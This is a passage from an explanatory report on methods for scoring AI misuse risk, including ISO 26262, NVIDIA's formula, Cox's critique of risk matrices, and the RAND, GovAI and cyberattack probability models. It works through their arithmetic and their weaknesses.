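
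2^(*a* − 1) × 2^(*b* − 1) = 2^(*a* + *b* − 2)

If each step up doubles the underlying quantity, the levels are logarithms. A larger sum of levels then always means a larger product of quantities, so adding the levels ranks risks exactly as multiplying the quantities would. The same is true for any fixed ratio, and a tenfold step is the easiest to work with.

Suppose a system has a million users (10⁶), one user in 100,000 tries to cause a particular harm each year (10⁻⁵), and one attempt in 100 succeeds (10⁻²). Multiplying these values gives 0.1 successes a year. An assessor who uses the exponents 6, −5 and −2 as levels can add them to get −1, which stands for the same result, 10⁻¹.

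A scheme with a plus sign in its formula is therefore not necessarily additive in the sense of the earlier sections. The objection to adding capability and user access applies when the levels measure the quantities themselves, but not when they measure the logarithms of those quantities.

Plain addition works only if one step represents the same ratio for every factor, though. If one step of user access means ten times as many users, but one step of capability only doubles an attacker's chance of success, addition treats a doubling as equal to a tenfold increase. To correct this, the assessor would have to multiply the capability levels by 0.30, the base-10 logarithm of 2. Rounding errors also compound. If each level covers a tenfold range, the product of three factors could fall anywhere within a thousandfold range.

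Logarithmic levels also have no zero, because each step down divides the quantity by ten. A scheme therefore needs a separate category for a system that nobody can use.

### The car industry's table

ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronic systems in road vehicles, is a well-established scheme that works this way. Engineers take a possible malfunction and rate it on three factors:

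- Severity, from S1 (light or moderate injuries) to S3 (injuries that people may not survive).
- Exposure, from E1 to E4, which is how much of the time the vehicle is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous.
- Controllability, from C1 to C3, where C3 means that drivers and others would find it hardest to avoid harm.

They then look up the combination in a table with 36 cells. The result is an Automotive Safety Integrity Level from A to D, with D the most demanding, or "QM", which means ordinary quality management is enough. The standard gives only the table, but adding the three level numbers reproduces every cell.

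| Severity + exposure + controllability | Result | Number of combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 6 | QM | 18 |
| 7 | A | 8 |
| 8 | B | 6 |
| 9 | C | 3 |
| 10 | D | 1 |

Addition is roughly justified for exposure and controllability, because a step on either factor represents something like a tenfold change. In the standard's guidance, E2 covers situations that occupy less than 1% of operating time, E3 covers 1% to 10%, and E4 covers more than 10%. The share of drivers who can't avoid harm is at most 1% at C1, at most 10% at C2, and more than 10% at C3.

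Severity has no such numbers. Because the table lets one step of severity offset one step of exposure, it implies that an injury at S3 is about ten times as bad as one at S2. This is a moral judgement, perhaps a reasonable one, that a reader of the table could easily miss.

The standard also has classes S0, E0 and C0, for malfunctions that injure nobody, situations that are almost unimaginable, and events that anyone can control. Each gives its scale the zero it would otherwise lack. Any one of them removes the need for an integrity level, so a malfunction that injures nobody needs none, however frequent it is.

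An AI scheme could copy this structure, with user access in place of exposure and safeguards in place of controllability. Assigning the ratings would be harder, because a car maker can measure how much driving happens on wet roads, but no one has comparable records of how many people would try to misuse a new model.

### NVIDIA's formula

The framework from NVIDIA, a chip company that also releases AI models, uses levels in two ways. *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) describes a preliminary rating followed by a detailed one.

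The preliminary rating scores a model from 1 to 5 on its intended use, its capabilities and its autonomy, and keeps the highest of the three. Taking the maximum of ordinal levels is legitimate if a 4 for autonomy is about as serious as a 4 for intended use, but it can still give odd results. Software that detects objects in a shop rates 1 for both use and capabilities. If it acts as an agent without asking for approval, it rates 5 for autonomy, which puts it in the same category as a frontier model. Ordinary safeguards don't lower this rating, but technical restrictions that limit the model to a narrow use can.

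The detailed rating gives each hazard a score from this formula:

Risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

| Component | Possible ratings |
|---|---|
| Frequency | 1 (very low probability), 2 (low), 3 (medium), 4 (high) |
| Duration | 0.5 (transient), 1 (intermittent), 2 (permanent) |
| Speed of onset | 0.5 (gradual), 1 (rapid), 2 (instantaneous) |
| Detectability | 0.5 (easy to detect), 1 (hard to detect), 2 (latent fault) |
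| Predictability | 0.5 (localised), 1 (uniform), 2 (random) |

Simkin and colleagues correctly give the range as 1 to 64. The lowest ratings give 1 × (0.5 + 0.5) × (0.5 + 0.5) = 1, and the highest give 4 × (2 + 2) × (2 + 2) = 64.

They score their worked template less carefully. It gives a disinformation hazard a score of 49, which no combination of ratings can produce, since the highest possible score below 64 is 48. Three controls then reduce the score to 5: blocking toxic prompts, limiting how fast people can use the system, and adding a hidden watermark. A score of 5 is possible, but reaching it from 48 by changing only the components those controls affect requires frequency to drop from the highest rating to the lowest. Blocking toxic prompts would have to turn a high probability of disinformation into a very low one, which is a lot to expect from a filter.

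The component scales also fit the formula badly. The formula adds duration, onset, detectability and predictability in pairs, although their scales roughly follow a doubling pattern that suits multiplication. It multiplies by frequency, although that scale rises in equal steps, so a "high" probability counts for only four times as much as a "very low" one. If "high" meant a 50% chance in a year and "very low" meant 0.1%, the true ratio would be 500.

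A more serious problem is that the severity term, duration plus speed of onset, leaves out how bad the harm is. Two invented hazards illustrate this. In the first, an assistant suddenly and permanently deletes a user's notes, and the user notices at once. With a medium probability and random timing, this scores 3 × (2 + 2) × (0.5 + 2) = 30. In the second, a model helps an attacker towards a chemical attack. With a very low probability, permanent effects, gradual onset, a latent (hard-to-spot) fault and random timing, this scores 1 × (2 + 0.5) × (2 + 2) = 10. The lost notes score three times as high, and a better frequency scale wouldn't fix this because the formula has no term for the number of victims.

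Simkin and colleagues say that the exact score for a single risk offers little insight and that the relative level across models and types of risk is more valuable. But a product of ordinal ratings can't guarantee that the relative levels are right.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the 2025 review of twelve companies' frameworks, including NVIDIA's, makes the more basic criticism that companies don't clearly state the most risk they will accept. Its standard is a limit given as a probability and a severity. Every company scored below 25% on this, often because its thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. NVIDIA's scale has the same weakness, since it gives no number for "high probability". NVIDIA's framework also bases the need for senior approval on the preliminary rating from 1 to 5, not on the hazard's score out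 of 64.

### How a risk matrix works

A risk matrix seems to avoid arithmetic. Its designer divides likelihood into bands for the rows and severity into bands for the columns, then colours each cell, usually green for risks to accept, yellow for risks to watch and red for risks to act on. An assessor finds the row and column that match a risk and reads off the colour.

In a risk matrix, the colouring of the cells is the composition rule. A designer can colour them to imitate a sum, a product, a minimum or any other rule. ISO 26262's table is a matrix with a third dimension. Using a table instead of a formula lets the designer treat a single combination as a special case, but it also makes it easy to colour the cells by eye, without checking whether the result agrees with any account of risk.

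In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), Cox defined risk as probability times severity, with both on scales from 0 to 1, and checked how often a matrix's colours would agree with that product. He found that the agreement was poor.

Very different risks can share a cell. On a grid with five equal bands each way, the bottom-left cell contains a risk with probability and severity both at 0.2 and another with both at 0.01. Multiplying probability by severity gives 0.04 for the first and 0.0001 for the second, so the two risks get the same colour although one is 400 times the other. Cox estimated that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

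A matrix can also put risks in the wrong order. For example, a two-by-two matrix might divide probability and severity at 0.5 and rate a risk as low if both values are below that, medium if one is above it and high if both are. A risk with a probability and severity of 0.49 has a product of about 0.24 and is rated low. A risk with a probability of 0.51 and a severity of 0.01 has a product of about 0.005 but is rated medium.

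Cox then looked for a colouring that would avoid the worst mistakes, requiring at minimum that every risk in a red cell be larger than every risk in a green one. No cell in the bottom row can then be red, because each includes probabilities, and therefore risks, close to zero. The same is true of the column with the lowest severity. A red cell also can't share an edge with a green one, because risk changes along the edge, so some points just inside the green cell will be riskier than some points just inside the red one.

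He added the conditions that a small rise in risk should never change the colour straight from green to red, and that cells with similar levels of risk should share a colour. With three colours, these conditions force the whole bottom row and left-hand column to be green. On a five-by-five grid, a 19% chance of the worst possible outcome would then be green. Few safety teams would accept that for a pandemic or a power grid failure. They can colour the cell red, but then some red risks will be smaller than some green ones.

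He also objects that a team can't decide how to spend its money from the colours alone, because they don't show how much risk each measure would remove or what it would cost. His other objection is that severity is ambiguous when the outcome is uncertain. If an attack has a 90% chance of doing nothing and a 10% chance of killing hundreds of people, one assessor might rate the severity of the typical outcome and another that of the worst.

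#### When likely harms are mild and severe harms are rare

In Cox's most damaging case, severity falls as probability rises. In his example, all the risks lie on the line where probability equals 0.75 minus severity, and an assessor rates them with the same two-by-two matrix.

| Severity | Probability | Product | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.065 | Medium |
| 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.110 | Medium |
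| 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.135 | Low |
| 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.135 | Low |
| 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.065 | Medium |

Every risk rated medium along the line is smaller than every risk rated low. The product of the two values is highest in the middle, where both are below 0.5 and the matrix gives its lowest rating. Cox called such a matrix "worse than useless" because a team that followed its colours would do worse than one that chose at random.

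A perfect straight line is an extreme case, but the more common kinds of AI misuse may well tend to be less severe, partly because developers may restrict their most dangerous systems. Everyday fraud is common and usually does limited harm, while a biological weapons attack would be very rare and could be catastrophic. A company that put both in one matrix would have something like Cox's pattern.

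#### The defence

Defenders of matrices can reply that Cox tested them on a task they shouldn't be used for. When a meeting has two hours to cover fifty hazards, a matrix makes people write down separate judgements about likelihood and severity, and others can then challenge either one. The realistic alternative may be an unstructured argument. Cox recommended using matrices cautiously and clearly explaining the judgements behind the colours, and he noted how little research there was on whether matrices improve decisions. His results show that a matrix can mislead, but they don't measure how teams would do without one.

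The more convincing reply is technical. Many of the errors come from dividing the axes into equal bands. In *Improving Risk Matrices* (2012), Levine argued for logarithmic axes. If each band is ten times the one below, every cell covers a hundredfold range of risk, and cells whose likelihood and severity levels add up to the same sum cover the same range. When the sum rises by two, the new range starts where the old one ended. A single yellow diagonal between the green and red cells therefore guarantees that no green risk is larger than a red one, however likelihood and severity are correlated.

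Cox's result about the bottom row no longer applies either. The lowest band no longer reaches zero, so an unlikely catastrophe can be rated red without inconsistency.

A green risk can still be up to ten times as large as a yellow one. The guarantee also fails if the top severity band is open-ended, such as "more than 100 deaths", because 101 deaths and a million would then get the same level. The assessor also has to estimate numbers, and deciding whether a type of misuse has a yearly chance nearer to one in 100 or one in 10,000 is much harder than calling it "unlikely". But a team that can't tell those two apart doesn't have the knowledge that the colour implies.

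### The Global Risk Index

RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience chose the 57 tools in their Global Risk Index of biological tools from 1,131 in eight categories, according to Zakaria. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) gives 1,107 for what appears to be the same survey. The tiers indicate whether to act: the 13 Red tools call for action, the 15 Amber ones for considering it, and the other 29 for no immediate action.

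Zakaria's presentation lists the inputs to the composite score but gives no formula or table for combining them. The index also keeps the names of the 57 tools private, as Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues (2026) point out in their hackathon paper, *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*. They read this as a deliberate precaution, and it's sensible, since a public list of the most dangerous tools would help people who want to misuse them. But it means outsiders can't recalculate the scores or try another rule.

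The missing rule affects how to interpret the finding that 61.5% of Red tools (8 out of 13) are open source. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this top tier as having high misuse potential "due to dangerous capabilities and accessibility", so counting accessibility may itself have lifted open tools into it.

An invented example shows how strong this effect could be. There are 100 tools, 20 at each capability level from 1 to 5. Half the tools at every level are open, so capability and openness are unrelated. Each tool's score is its capability level plus its availability points, which are 2 for open tools and 1 for restricted tools. The tools that score 6 or more are the 20 open ones at levels 4 and 5 and the 10 restricted ones at level 5. Open tools are 50% of the whole set but 67% of this top tier. If open tools got 3 points instead of 2, the 20 highest-scoring tools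 would all be open.

Working out how much of the 61.5% comes from the scoring would require knowing what share of all 57 tools are fully open, and what share of the most capable tools are fully open when ranked on capability alone. Chan and colleagues report that 82.5% of the 57 have at least one open-source component, but that is a looser test than being fully open, so it can't serve as the comparison. The tier has only 13 tools, so reclassifying one as fully open or not would change the percentage by about 8 points.

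Chan and colleagues also report better evidence about openness. Across the tools in the detailed assessment, misuse-relevant capabilities and accessibility were not correlated. This result compares the two inputs before they are combined, so it can't be an artifact of the composite score. It suggests that developers weren't keeping the more dangerous tools closed, which is the worry that the 61.5% figure seemed to confirm. But with 57 tools, a correlation weaker than about 0.26 in either direction couldn't be distinguished from chance.

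The 61.5% figure is still useful for deciding where to act. An open tool with dangerous capabilities is a more urgent problem than a closed one, and a score meant to set priorities should reflect that. But it would be a mistake to present the figure as a finding about how open dangerous tools are.

RAND is planning a calculator that will assess a tool's risk after developers enter its characteristics and their deployment choices. If it showed the capability result separately from the combined one, developers could see how much of the score came from the tool and how much from how they release it.

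### RAND's two axes

In February 2026 RAND published another scheme, *Developing a Risk-Scoring Tool for Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Biological Design*. It scores changes to a virus rather than scoring AI tools, and covers five kinds of viral function. According to ThinkTankWeekly, which summarises think-tank reports, one axis is how severe the consequences of a change could be, and the other is how much technical capability a person would need to make it, including how much AI helps less skilled people.

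In this scheme, AI can alter the skill that a given change requires, but not the severity of the change. An assessor can therefore mark the same change twice, once without AI and once with it, and read the uplift as the distance between the two marks. Assessors start with a harm and consider who could cause it, rather than starting with a tool and considering what someone could do with it, as in the Global Risk Index.

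The distance moved along the skill axis means little without an estimate of how many more people could do the task at each lower level. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people in the world could make a certain change unaided and that each level down multiplies the number by ten. If AI lowers the requirement by two levels, 10,000 people could make it. If each level only doubles the number, 400 could. An ordinal axis shows both cases as the same move. The likelihood of an attack also depends on how many of those people would want to carry one out, which neither axis measures.

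A single level for skill could also hide the step that stops most people. Chan and colleagues describe a randomised study of 153 participants in which AI models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks, although there were modest gains along the way. They contrast it with a 2026 study of computer-based tasks, where novices with AI help were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. If designing a change on a computer took level 5 skill and building it in a laboratory took level 4, AI that reduced the design work to level 2 would lower the overall requirement only to level 4. It would therefore help to rate the two kinds of skill separately and take the higher rating as the requirement. Ordinal levels allow this if the levels are comparable.

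RAND proposes the scoring system as a basis for regulatory red lines and for conditions on federal research funding. The order of the levels may be enough to set a red line, since a regulator can name the combinations of severity and skill it won't permit. Deciding how much to spend on preventing each combination would require an estimate of how many more attacks to expect when the required skill falls by one level.

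## Probability models of misuse

To estimate how many more attacks to expect when an attack takes less skill, an assessor has to work with numbers of people and attempts instead of levels. A probability model of misuse does this by multiplying four quantities:

Expected harm per year = people × attempts per person per year × chance of success per attempt × harm per success

Unlike ratings, these quantities all have a true zero, so an assessor can properly multiply them. The units cancel to leave deaths or dollars per year.

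Probability models of misuse account for an AI system's capability through its effects on how many people attempt misuse, how often they try, how likely they are to succeed, and how much damage they do. Capability has no separate term. The assessor runs the probability model once without the AI system and once with it, and the difference between the two results is the uplift.

If the people who might attempt misuse differ a lot, the assessor should multiply the number of people, attempts per person and success rate within each group, then add the results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 experts each make 2 attempts a year and succeed 10% of the time, while 10,000 novices each make 0.01 attempts a year and succeed 0.1% of the time. The experts account for 20 successes a year and the novices for 0.1. Multiplying the averages for all 10,100 people would give only about 0.6 successes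 a year, because it ignores that the people most likely to succeed also try most often.

### GovAI's six parameters

Luca Righetti's bioterrorism report for GovAI models a single scenario, in which one person or a very small group engineers a virus and causes an epidemic with at least 10,000 deaths. The model multiplies six parameters:

- *A*, the number of people with a given level of education and enough money.
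- *L*, the share of them who could make a virus in a laboratory.
- *O*, the share of those who could also overcome the practical obstacles outside the laboratory, including detection.
- *R*, the share of those who would try in a given year.
- *E*, the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic.
- *D*, the number of deaths if it does.

Righetti then supposes that future AI systems pass two thresholds. They pass the first if, in a randomised trial, they enable an extra 10 in every 100 science graduates to complete the laboratory work. They pass the second if a panel of judges rates the attack plans that graduates produce with AI as satisfactory. The estimates assume that nobody has added safeguards in response.

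| Group | *A* | *L*, before → after | *O* | *R* per million, before → after | Attacks per year, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhDs in laboratory biology | 150,000 | 20% → 40% | 67% | 0.3 → 0.3 | 0.0060 → 0.0121 |
| Science graduates | 20 million | 1% → 11% | 26% | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.0016 → 0.0343 |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1% → 1% | 26% | 0.01 → 0.02 | 0.0005 → 0.0104 |

The last column is the product of the others. It adds up to 0.0081 attacks a year before the thresholds and 0.0568 after. With *E* at 20%, the yearly chance of an epidemic is about 0.16% before and 1.1% after. Righetti reports similar figures from computer simulations: 0.15% before (90% range 0.02% to 1.4%) and 1.05% after (0.15% to 12.75%).

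Repeating this calculation from the summary tables could easily give a different answer. Those tables label *O* as the share who would be "caught or stopped", but a more detailed table gives nearly the same figures as success rates. The executive summary also has 33% instead of 26% for the two larger groups. Using 33% as a success rate gives 0.17% without AI help and 1.4% with it. Taking the label literally gives 0.17% and 2.4%. The literal reading would be a hard mistake to notice because it barely changes the figure without AI help.

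As the table shows, total expected attacks rise only sevenfold because biology PhDs account for about three-quarters of them at the start, and the number expected from this group only doubles. Expected attacks by science graduates rise 22 times, because their ability rises 11 times and their attempt rate doubles. Righetti's estimate of how many people could carry out an attack rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but most of the newly capable people belong to groups that are less likely to try.

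Passing the threshold for attack planning doesn't change *O*, because Righetti assumes that two effects roughly cancel. AI helps people with the practical obstacles, but the people who need AI to succeed in the laboratory are probably less able than those who would have succeeded without it. The selection argument is reasonable, but no measurement supports the assumption that the effects are roughly equal.

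The attempt rate is even harder to estimate. Past cases involving chemical, biological and similar weapons suggest about 0.01 attempts per million science graduates a year, while a comparison with other rare violence suggests about 0.1 per million people. Some respondents to a separate survey gave answers as high as 100. Righetti's estimate of 0.03 is between the first two figures, with a 90% range of 0.003 to 0.3. He considers the evidence for the number of people and the size of epidemics much stronger than the evidence for the attempt rate.

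He doubled the attempt rate for graduates because he reasoned that more people will try if they expect to succeed. This change has a larger effect when success rates also rise. With the central values in the table, raising only the laboratory success rates would increase the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.16% to 0.69%, and raising only the attempt rates would increase it to 0.20%. Raising both would increase it to 1.1%, so about two-fifths of the increase depends on the two changes happening together.

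### Why the ranges are so wide

Multiplying uncertain numbers compounds the errors in each factor and also pulls the mean away from the median (the middle value). In an invented example, each factor is independent and equally likely to be 1, 3 or 9. A single factor has a median of 3 and a mean of about 4.3. The product of two factors has a median of 9 and a mean of about 18.8, and the product of three has a median of 27 and a mean of about 81.4.

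| Number of factors | Lowest product | Median | Mean | Highest product | Mean ÷ median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 4.3 | 9 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 18.8 | 81 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 1 | 27 | 81.4 | 729 | 3.0 |

A few very large products pull the mean above the median. With three factors, the lowest product is 1, the median is 27 and the highest is 729. The lowest and highest each differ from the median by a factor of 27, but the highest is 702 above it and the lowest is only 26 below, so the lowest does little to bring the mean down.

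Adding the medians of several groups doesn't generally give the median of their combined total. If two groups each have a total that is equally likely to be 1, 3 or 9, their medians add up to 6. But the nine equally likely sums are 2, 4, 4, 6, 10, 10, 12, 12 and 18, whose median is 10. Adding the two groups' means does give the mean of the combined total, about 8.7.

GovAI's figures show the same kind of mismatch. The yearly chances of an attack for the three groups are 0.35%, 0.1% and 0.05%, which sum to 0.5%, but the figure for all three together is 1%. The difference isn't discussed in the appendix, but skewed distributions are a likely explanation. Most of the parameters in the appendix have them. Many are lognormal, meaning their logarithms follow a bell curve and the values themselves have a long upper tail. The simulation draws a random value for each parameter, multiplies the values,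 and repeats this 100,000 times, so its medians are unlikely to match a product of central values exactly. Some of the central values also aren't medians. The 2.5 million deaths for *D* is an average over a range from 0.1 million to 10 million, and a lognormal curve with that 90% range would have a median of 1 million.

The difference between mean and median matters most for the headline result, that "expected deaths" rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. An expected number is a mean, but these figures are the medians of the simulations. Their 90% ranges run from 146 to 35,000 and from 1,200 to 305,000. If the results are roughly lognormal, ranges that wide imply means about four times the medians, or around 8,000 and 58,000. The increase would then be about 50,000 deaths a year instead of 12,000. At the report's value of $8.75 million per life, that is over $400 billion a year instead of about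 $100 billion. A developer deciding how much to spend on safeguards should use the mean, because rare, very large epidemics account for much of the harm that safeguards would prevent.

### What the reviewers changed

Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting events) reviewed the model in March and April 2025. Righetti gave them a draft of his reasoning and asked them to spend about five hours on their own estimates. They entered a low and a high value for each parameter, saw the model's resulting estimates, and then gave final estimates, which could differ from the model's. Afterwards they saw a summary of everyone's answers and could revise their own.

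The reviewers' median estimate of the yearly chance of an epidemic rose from 0.1% to 0.6%, a little below Righetti's figures. Expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000. The reviewers disagreed widely, and for some parameters one reviewer's whole 90% range lay above another's.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because all eleven had read Righetti's numbers before giving their own, a trade-off he acknowledges. In a larger survey, 46 experts and 22 superforecasters answered related questions without seeing his estimates. He gave its results little weight for some parameters, partly because some participants seemed to have misread the questions. Nobody can check either set of answers against events, since no attack of this kind has happened.

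The experts were also less convinced than Righetti that AI would make a large difference. Their median estimate of the chance of an epidemic tripled, from 0.2% to 0.6%, while his rose sevenfold. Their median estimate of expected deaths rose only 1.4-fold, from 5,000 to 7,000. One person who expected epidemics of the same size in both cases would have to raise both estimates by the same factor, but the group's medians can rise by different factors because the median answers to the two questions can come from different people.

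Uncertainty grew at each step of the model. The reviewers' estimates varied by a factor of about 10 for the number of capable people, 100 for the chance of an epidemic, and 1,000 for the number of deaths. An assessor who only needs to know whether there are thousands or millions of capable people can therefore use the early steps, even if the final death toll is too uncertain to use.

### Nine kinds of cyberattack

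Cybercrime suits a probability model better than rarer kinds of misuse do, because attacks are frequent and leave some records. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each scenario has four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts per attacker per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage in dollars if it does.

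They divide the probability of success into steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' methods into 14 tactics, such as gaining initial access and moving through a network. An attack has to succeed at every tactic in its scenario, so those probabilities multiply. Within a tactic there are three possibilities:

- The attacker needs all of several techniques, so their probabilities multiply.
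- Any one technique is enough and the attacker can try them all, so the probabilities combine by noisy-OR.
- Any one is enough but the attacker can try only one.

If two independent techniques each work half the time, an attacker who can try both succeeds 75% of the time, while one who has to choose between them succeeds 50% of the time. Treating the second attacker like the first would overstate the risk.

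The steps and factors form a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each quantity has a probability distribution that depends on the quantities with arrows leading to it. Scores on two tests of hacking ability, Cybench and BountyBench, are at the top of the network. Changing a score changes the estimates for the attackers, the steps and the damage, and therefore the expected yearly loss. Murray and colleagues can then compare a world without useful AI, one with the best AI of October 2025, and one in which AI can solve every task in both tests.

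No data connect a test score to a number of attackers, so Murray and colleagues relied on estimates. For one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, nine cybersecurity experts each made 50 estimates. For each estimate, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay in between. They then discussed their reasons and estimated again. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five experts with different backgrounds, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

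The simulation draws all its values from one expert at a time. An expert who expects many attackers may also expect high damage. Mixing answers from different experts would lose that connection and make extreme totals look less likely than the experts believe.

#### Results

Expected losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios with the best AI of October 2025, and losses from phishing by amateurs rose the most. Expected losses were even higher with AI that could solve every task. The systems behind the October 2025 scores solved 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench, so we can probably infer little from these results about a model like Mythos 5.1.

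The sizes of the increases are much less reliable than their direction. In the one scenario that both human and simulated experts assessed, their probability estimates differed by an average of no more than 6%. But the simulated experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. If the estimates of the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage were each 70% too low, the expected loss would be 97% too low. The human experts sometimes estimated an increase in total risk more than ten times as large as the simulated experts did. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

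In the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, AI appeared to reduce losses. The simulated experts argued that the tools of the time could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. Part of the drop, though, comes from the way the model handles uncertainty. It calculates the mean of a quantity as

mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

Suppose, with invented figures, that an expert who isn't considering AI estimates 100 attacks, with a range of 50 to 1,000. The mean is about 242. A simulated expert who does consider AI raises the best guess to 120 but gives a range of only 80 to 200, so the mean falls by almost half, to about 127. Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetric ranges than those in the baseline, so a fall in these scenarios isn't good evidence that AI makes anyone safer.

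#### Dividing up the increase

Murray and colleagues used Shapley values to find out which factor was driving the increases. This method from game theory divides a joint result among its contributors by changing the factors one at a time in every possible order and averaging how much each one adds.

When losses are a product of several factors, the amount of an increase attributed to each factor depends on the order in which they change. Suppose the number of attackers doubles and their success rate quadruples, so that losses rise from 1 to 8. If the number of attackers changes first, it adds 1 and the success rate adds 6. If the success rate changes first, it adds 3 and the number of attackers adds 4. Taking logarithms removes the problem by turning the product into a sum. The number of attackers then accounts for log 2 ÷ log 8, or one third, of the increase and the success rate for two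 thirds, whatever the order.

No single factor dominated across the nine scenarios. A factor that drove the increase in one scenario could contribute little in another, or even fall. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor because, in the simulated experts' responses, infrastructure and the risk of arrest would still limit how often people attack. A risk score that used AI capability only to raise the chance of success would therefore miss part of the increase in many of these scenarios. But eight of the nine results rest on simulated experts, and the shares don't reflect the size of the change, so a factor with a large share could account for most of a 5% increase or most of a tenfold one.

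The uncertainty about total losses was also spread across the four factors, so knowing any one of them exactly would still leave much of it. In GovAI's model, by contrast, the uncertainty comes mainly from how often biology PhDs would attempt an attack and how bad the worst epidemics could be, so better evidence on those two questions would reduce it most.

#### Where access belongs

Both models describe what happens when attackers can use all of the AI system's capabilities. Murray and colleagues leave out safeguards because, at the time, determined attackers could get round them. They suggest later adding a factor for the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted access.

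The access factor should multiply only the losses that AI adds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers cause $10 million of losses a year without AI and would cause $30 million if they all had it, and that a quarter of them get access. Multiplying the extra $20 million by 0.25 gives $5 million of uplift and $15 million in total. Multiplying the full $30 million by 0.25 gives $7.5 million, which is less than attackers would cause with no AI at all, because it leaves out attacks by the three-quarters without access. The $15 million estimate assumes that the attackers who get access gain as much from AI as the rest would, which may be wrong if, as in the earlier vetting example, they are more skilled.

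An assessor can add the totals for different scenarios, since they are all in dollars a year, as long as no loss is counted twice. One of the nine scenarios covers criminals who steal passwords and sell them to ransomware gangs, and its total includes losses from the resulting attacks. An assessor could add that total to those of the other ransomware scenarios, where attackers get in through exposed software, but not to an estimate of all ransomware losses. The nine scenarios together cover only part of cybercrime.

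### Routes that a chain leaves out

A common objection to such models is that a long chain of probabilities almost always produces a small number. Each extra step multiplies the result by a number below 1, so an analyst can make any danger look remote by dividing it into enough stages. Real attackers can also use routes outside the analyst's chain. If one route has five steps that each succeed 70% of the time, the chance of completing it is about 17%. With four independent routes like it, the chance that at least one works is about 52%, so a model of a single route would understate the risk by a factor of about three.

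Multiplying the probabilities of each step in an attack also gives too low a result if the assessor ignores that an attacker who passes one step is more likely to pass the next. Suppose that half of all attackers are skilled and pass any step 90% of the time, while the other half pass any step 10% of the time. The average pass rate is 50%, which gives 0.1% when multiplied over ten steps. The true figure is about 17%, because nearly everyone still in the attack after the first few steps is skilled.

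Murray and colleagues reduce this error by asking experts for the chance of success at each step given success at the one before. In the ten-step example, an estimate based only on the previous step would give about 8%, which is far better than 0.1% but still half the true figure. An expert who remembers that an attacker at step ten has already passed nine others would get the right answer, but that is hard to keep in mind over dozens of estimates. Using the test score as an input to the model also helps, because it accounts for whatever the steps have in common because of the AI system.

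Broader steps are a good answer to the objection that these models miss some routes to an attack, because a broad step already includes the alternatives. GovAI's *O* covers every practical obstacle outside the laboratory in one number, and Murray and colleagues often estimate a whole tactic without choosing a technique, especially for states whose methods are unknown. If the alternatives are worth separating, noisy-OR can combine them. An assessor can also compare the model's estimate for attacks without AI to the number recorded, which includes attacks by every route people have used so far. If the model predicts 10 successful attacks a year and the police record 40, the chain is missing something.

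A risk model that omits a route to harm can misestimate AI's effect, even when the same model is used to compare risk with and without AI. Suppose that, before AI, the modelled route and a missing route each cause $10 million of losses a year, and that AI doubles losses on the modelled route. If AI also doubles losses on the missing route, total risk doubles, as the model estimates. If AI doesn't affect the missing route, total risk rises by only half, and the model overstates the relative uplift. If the missing route instead becomes possible only because of AI, the model understates the uplift. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't handle entirely new kinds of attack, since these have no baseline. The problem is therefore more serious for new threats, which people most want to know about, than for familiar crimes.

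*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework meant to make such omissions less likely. Nuclear and aerospace engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to trace how failures could lead to an accident and to estimate how likely each sequence is. A reactor has known parts with known failure rates, but an AI system doesn't divide into parts in that way and may find routes to harm that its designers never considered. Assessors using the framework therefore go through a list of the system's aspects, such as its capabilities, its specialised knowledge and what its surroundings allow it to do. They trace pathways forward from these aspects to harm in society, and backward from harms to the aspects that could cause them.

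Assessors then place each pathway's likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and record their evidence and assumptions. A workbook combines the results into a report card. Bands are useful when a figure as precise as 1.05% can't be justified, and written assumptions let critics dispute specific points. Wisakanto and colleagues also want to include evidence from safety tests and other existing methods, which developers often report separately.

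Searching for more misuse pathways helps only if the assessor adds up their probabilities. Ten separate pathways, each with a yearly probability of 0.01% to 0.1%, have a combined yearly probability of about 0.1% to 1%, which is one band higher. A developer that checked each pathway individually against a 0.1% limit would approve all ten.

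## How capability, access and misuse affect one another

By choosing to add or multiply factors, an assessor makes an assumption about how much one factor changes the effect of another. The table gives an invented example in which the yearly risk of a certain cyberattack is set to 1 when the only AI system available is weak and has few users. The other values are multiples of that background risk.

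| | Narrow user access | Wide user access |
|---|---|---|
| Low capability | 1 | 3 |
| High capability | 2 | 6 |

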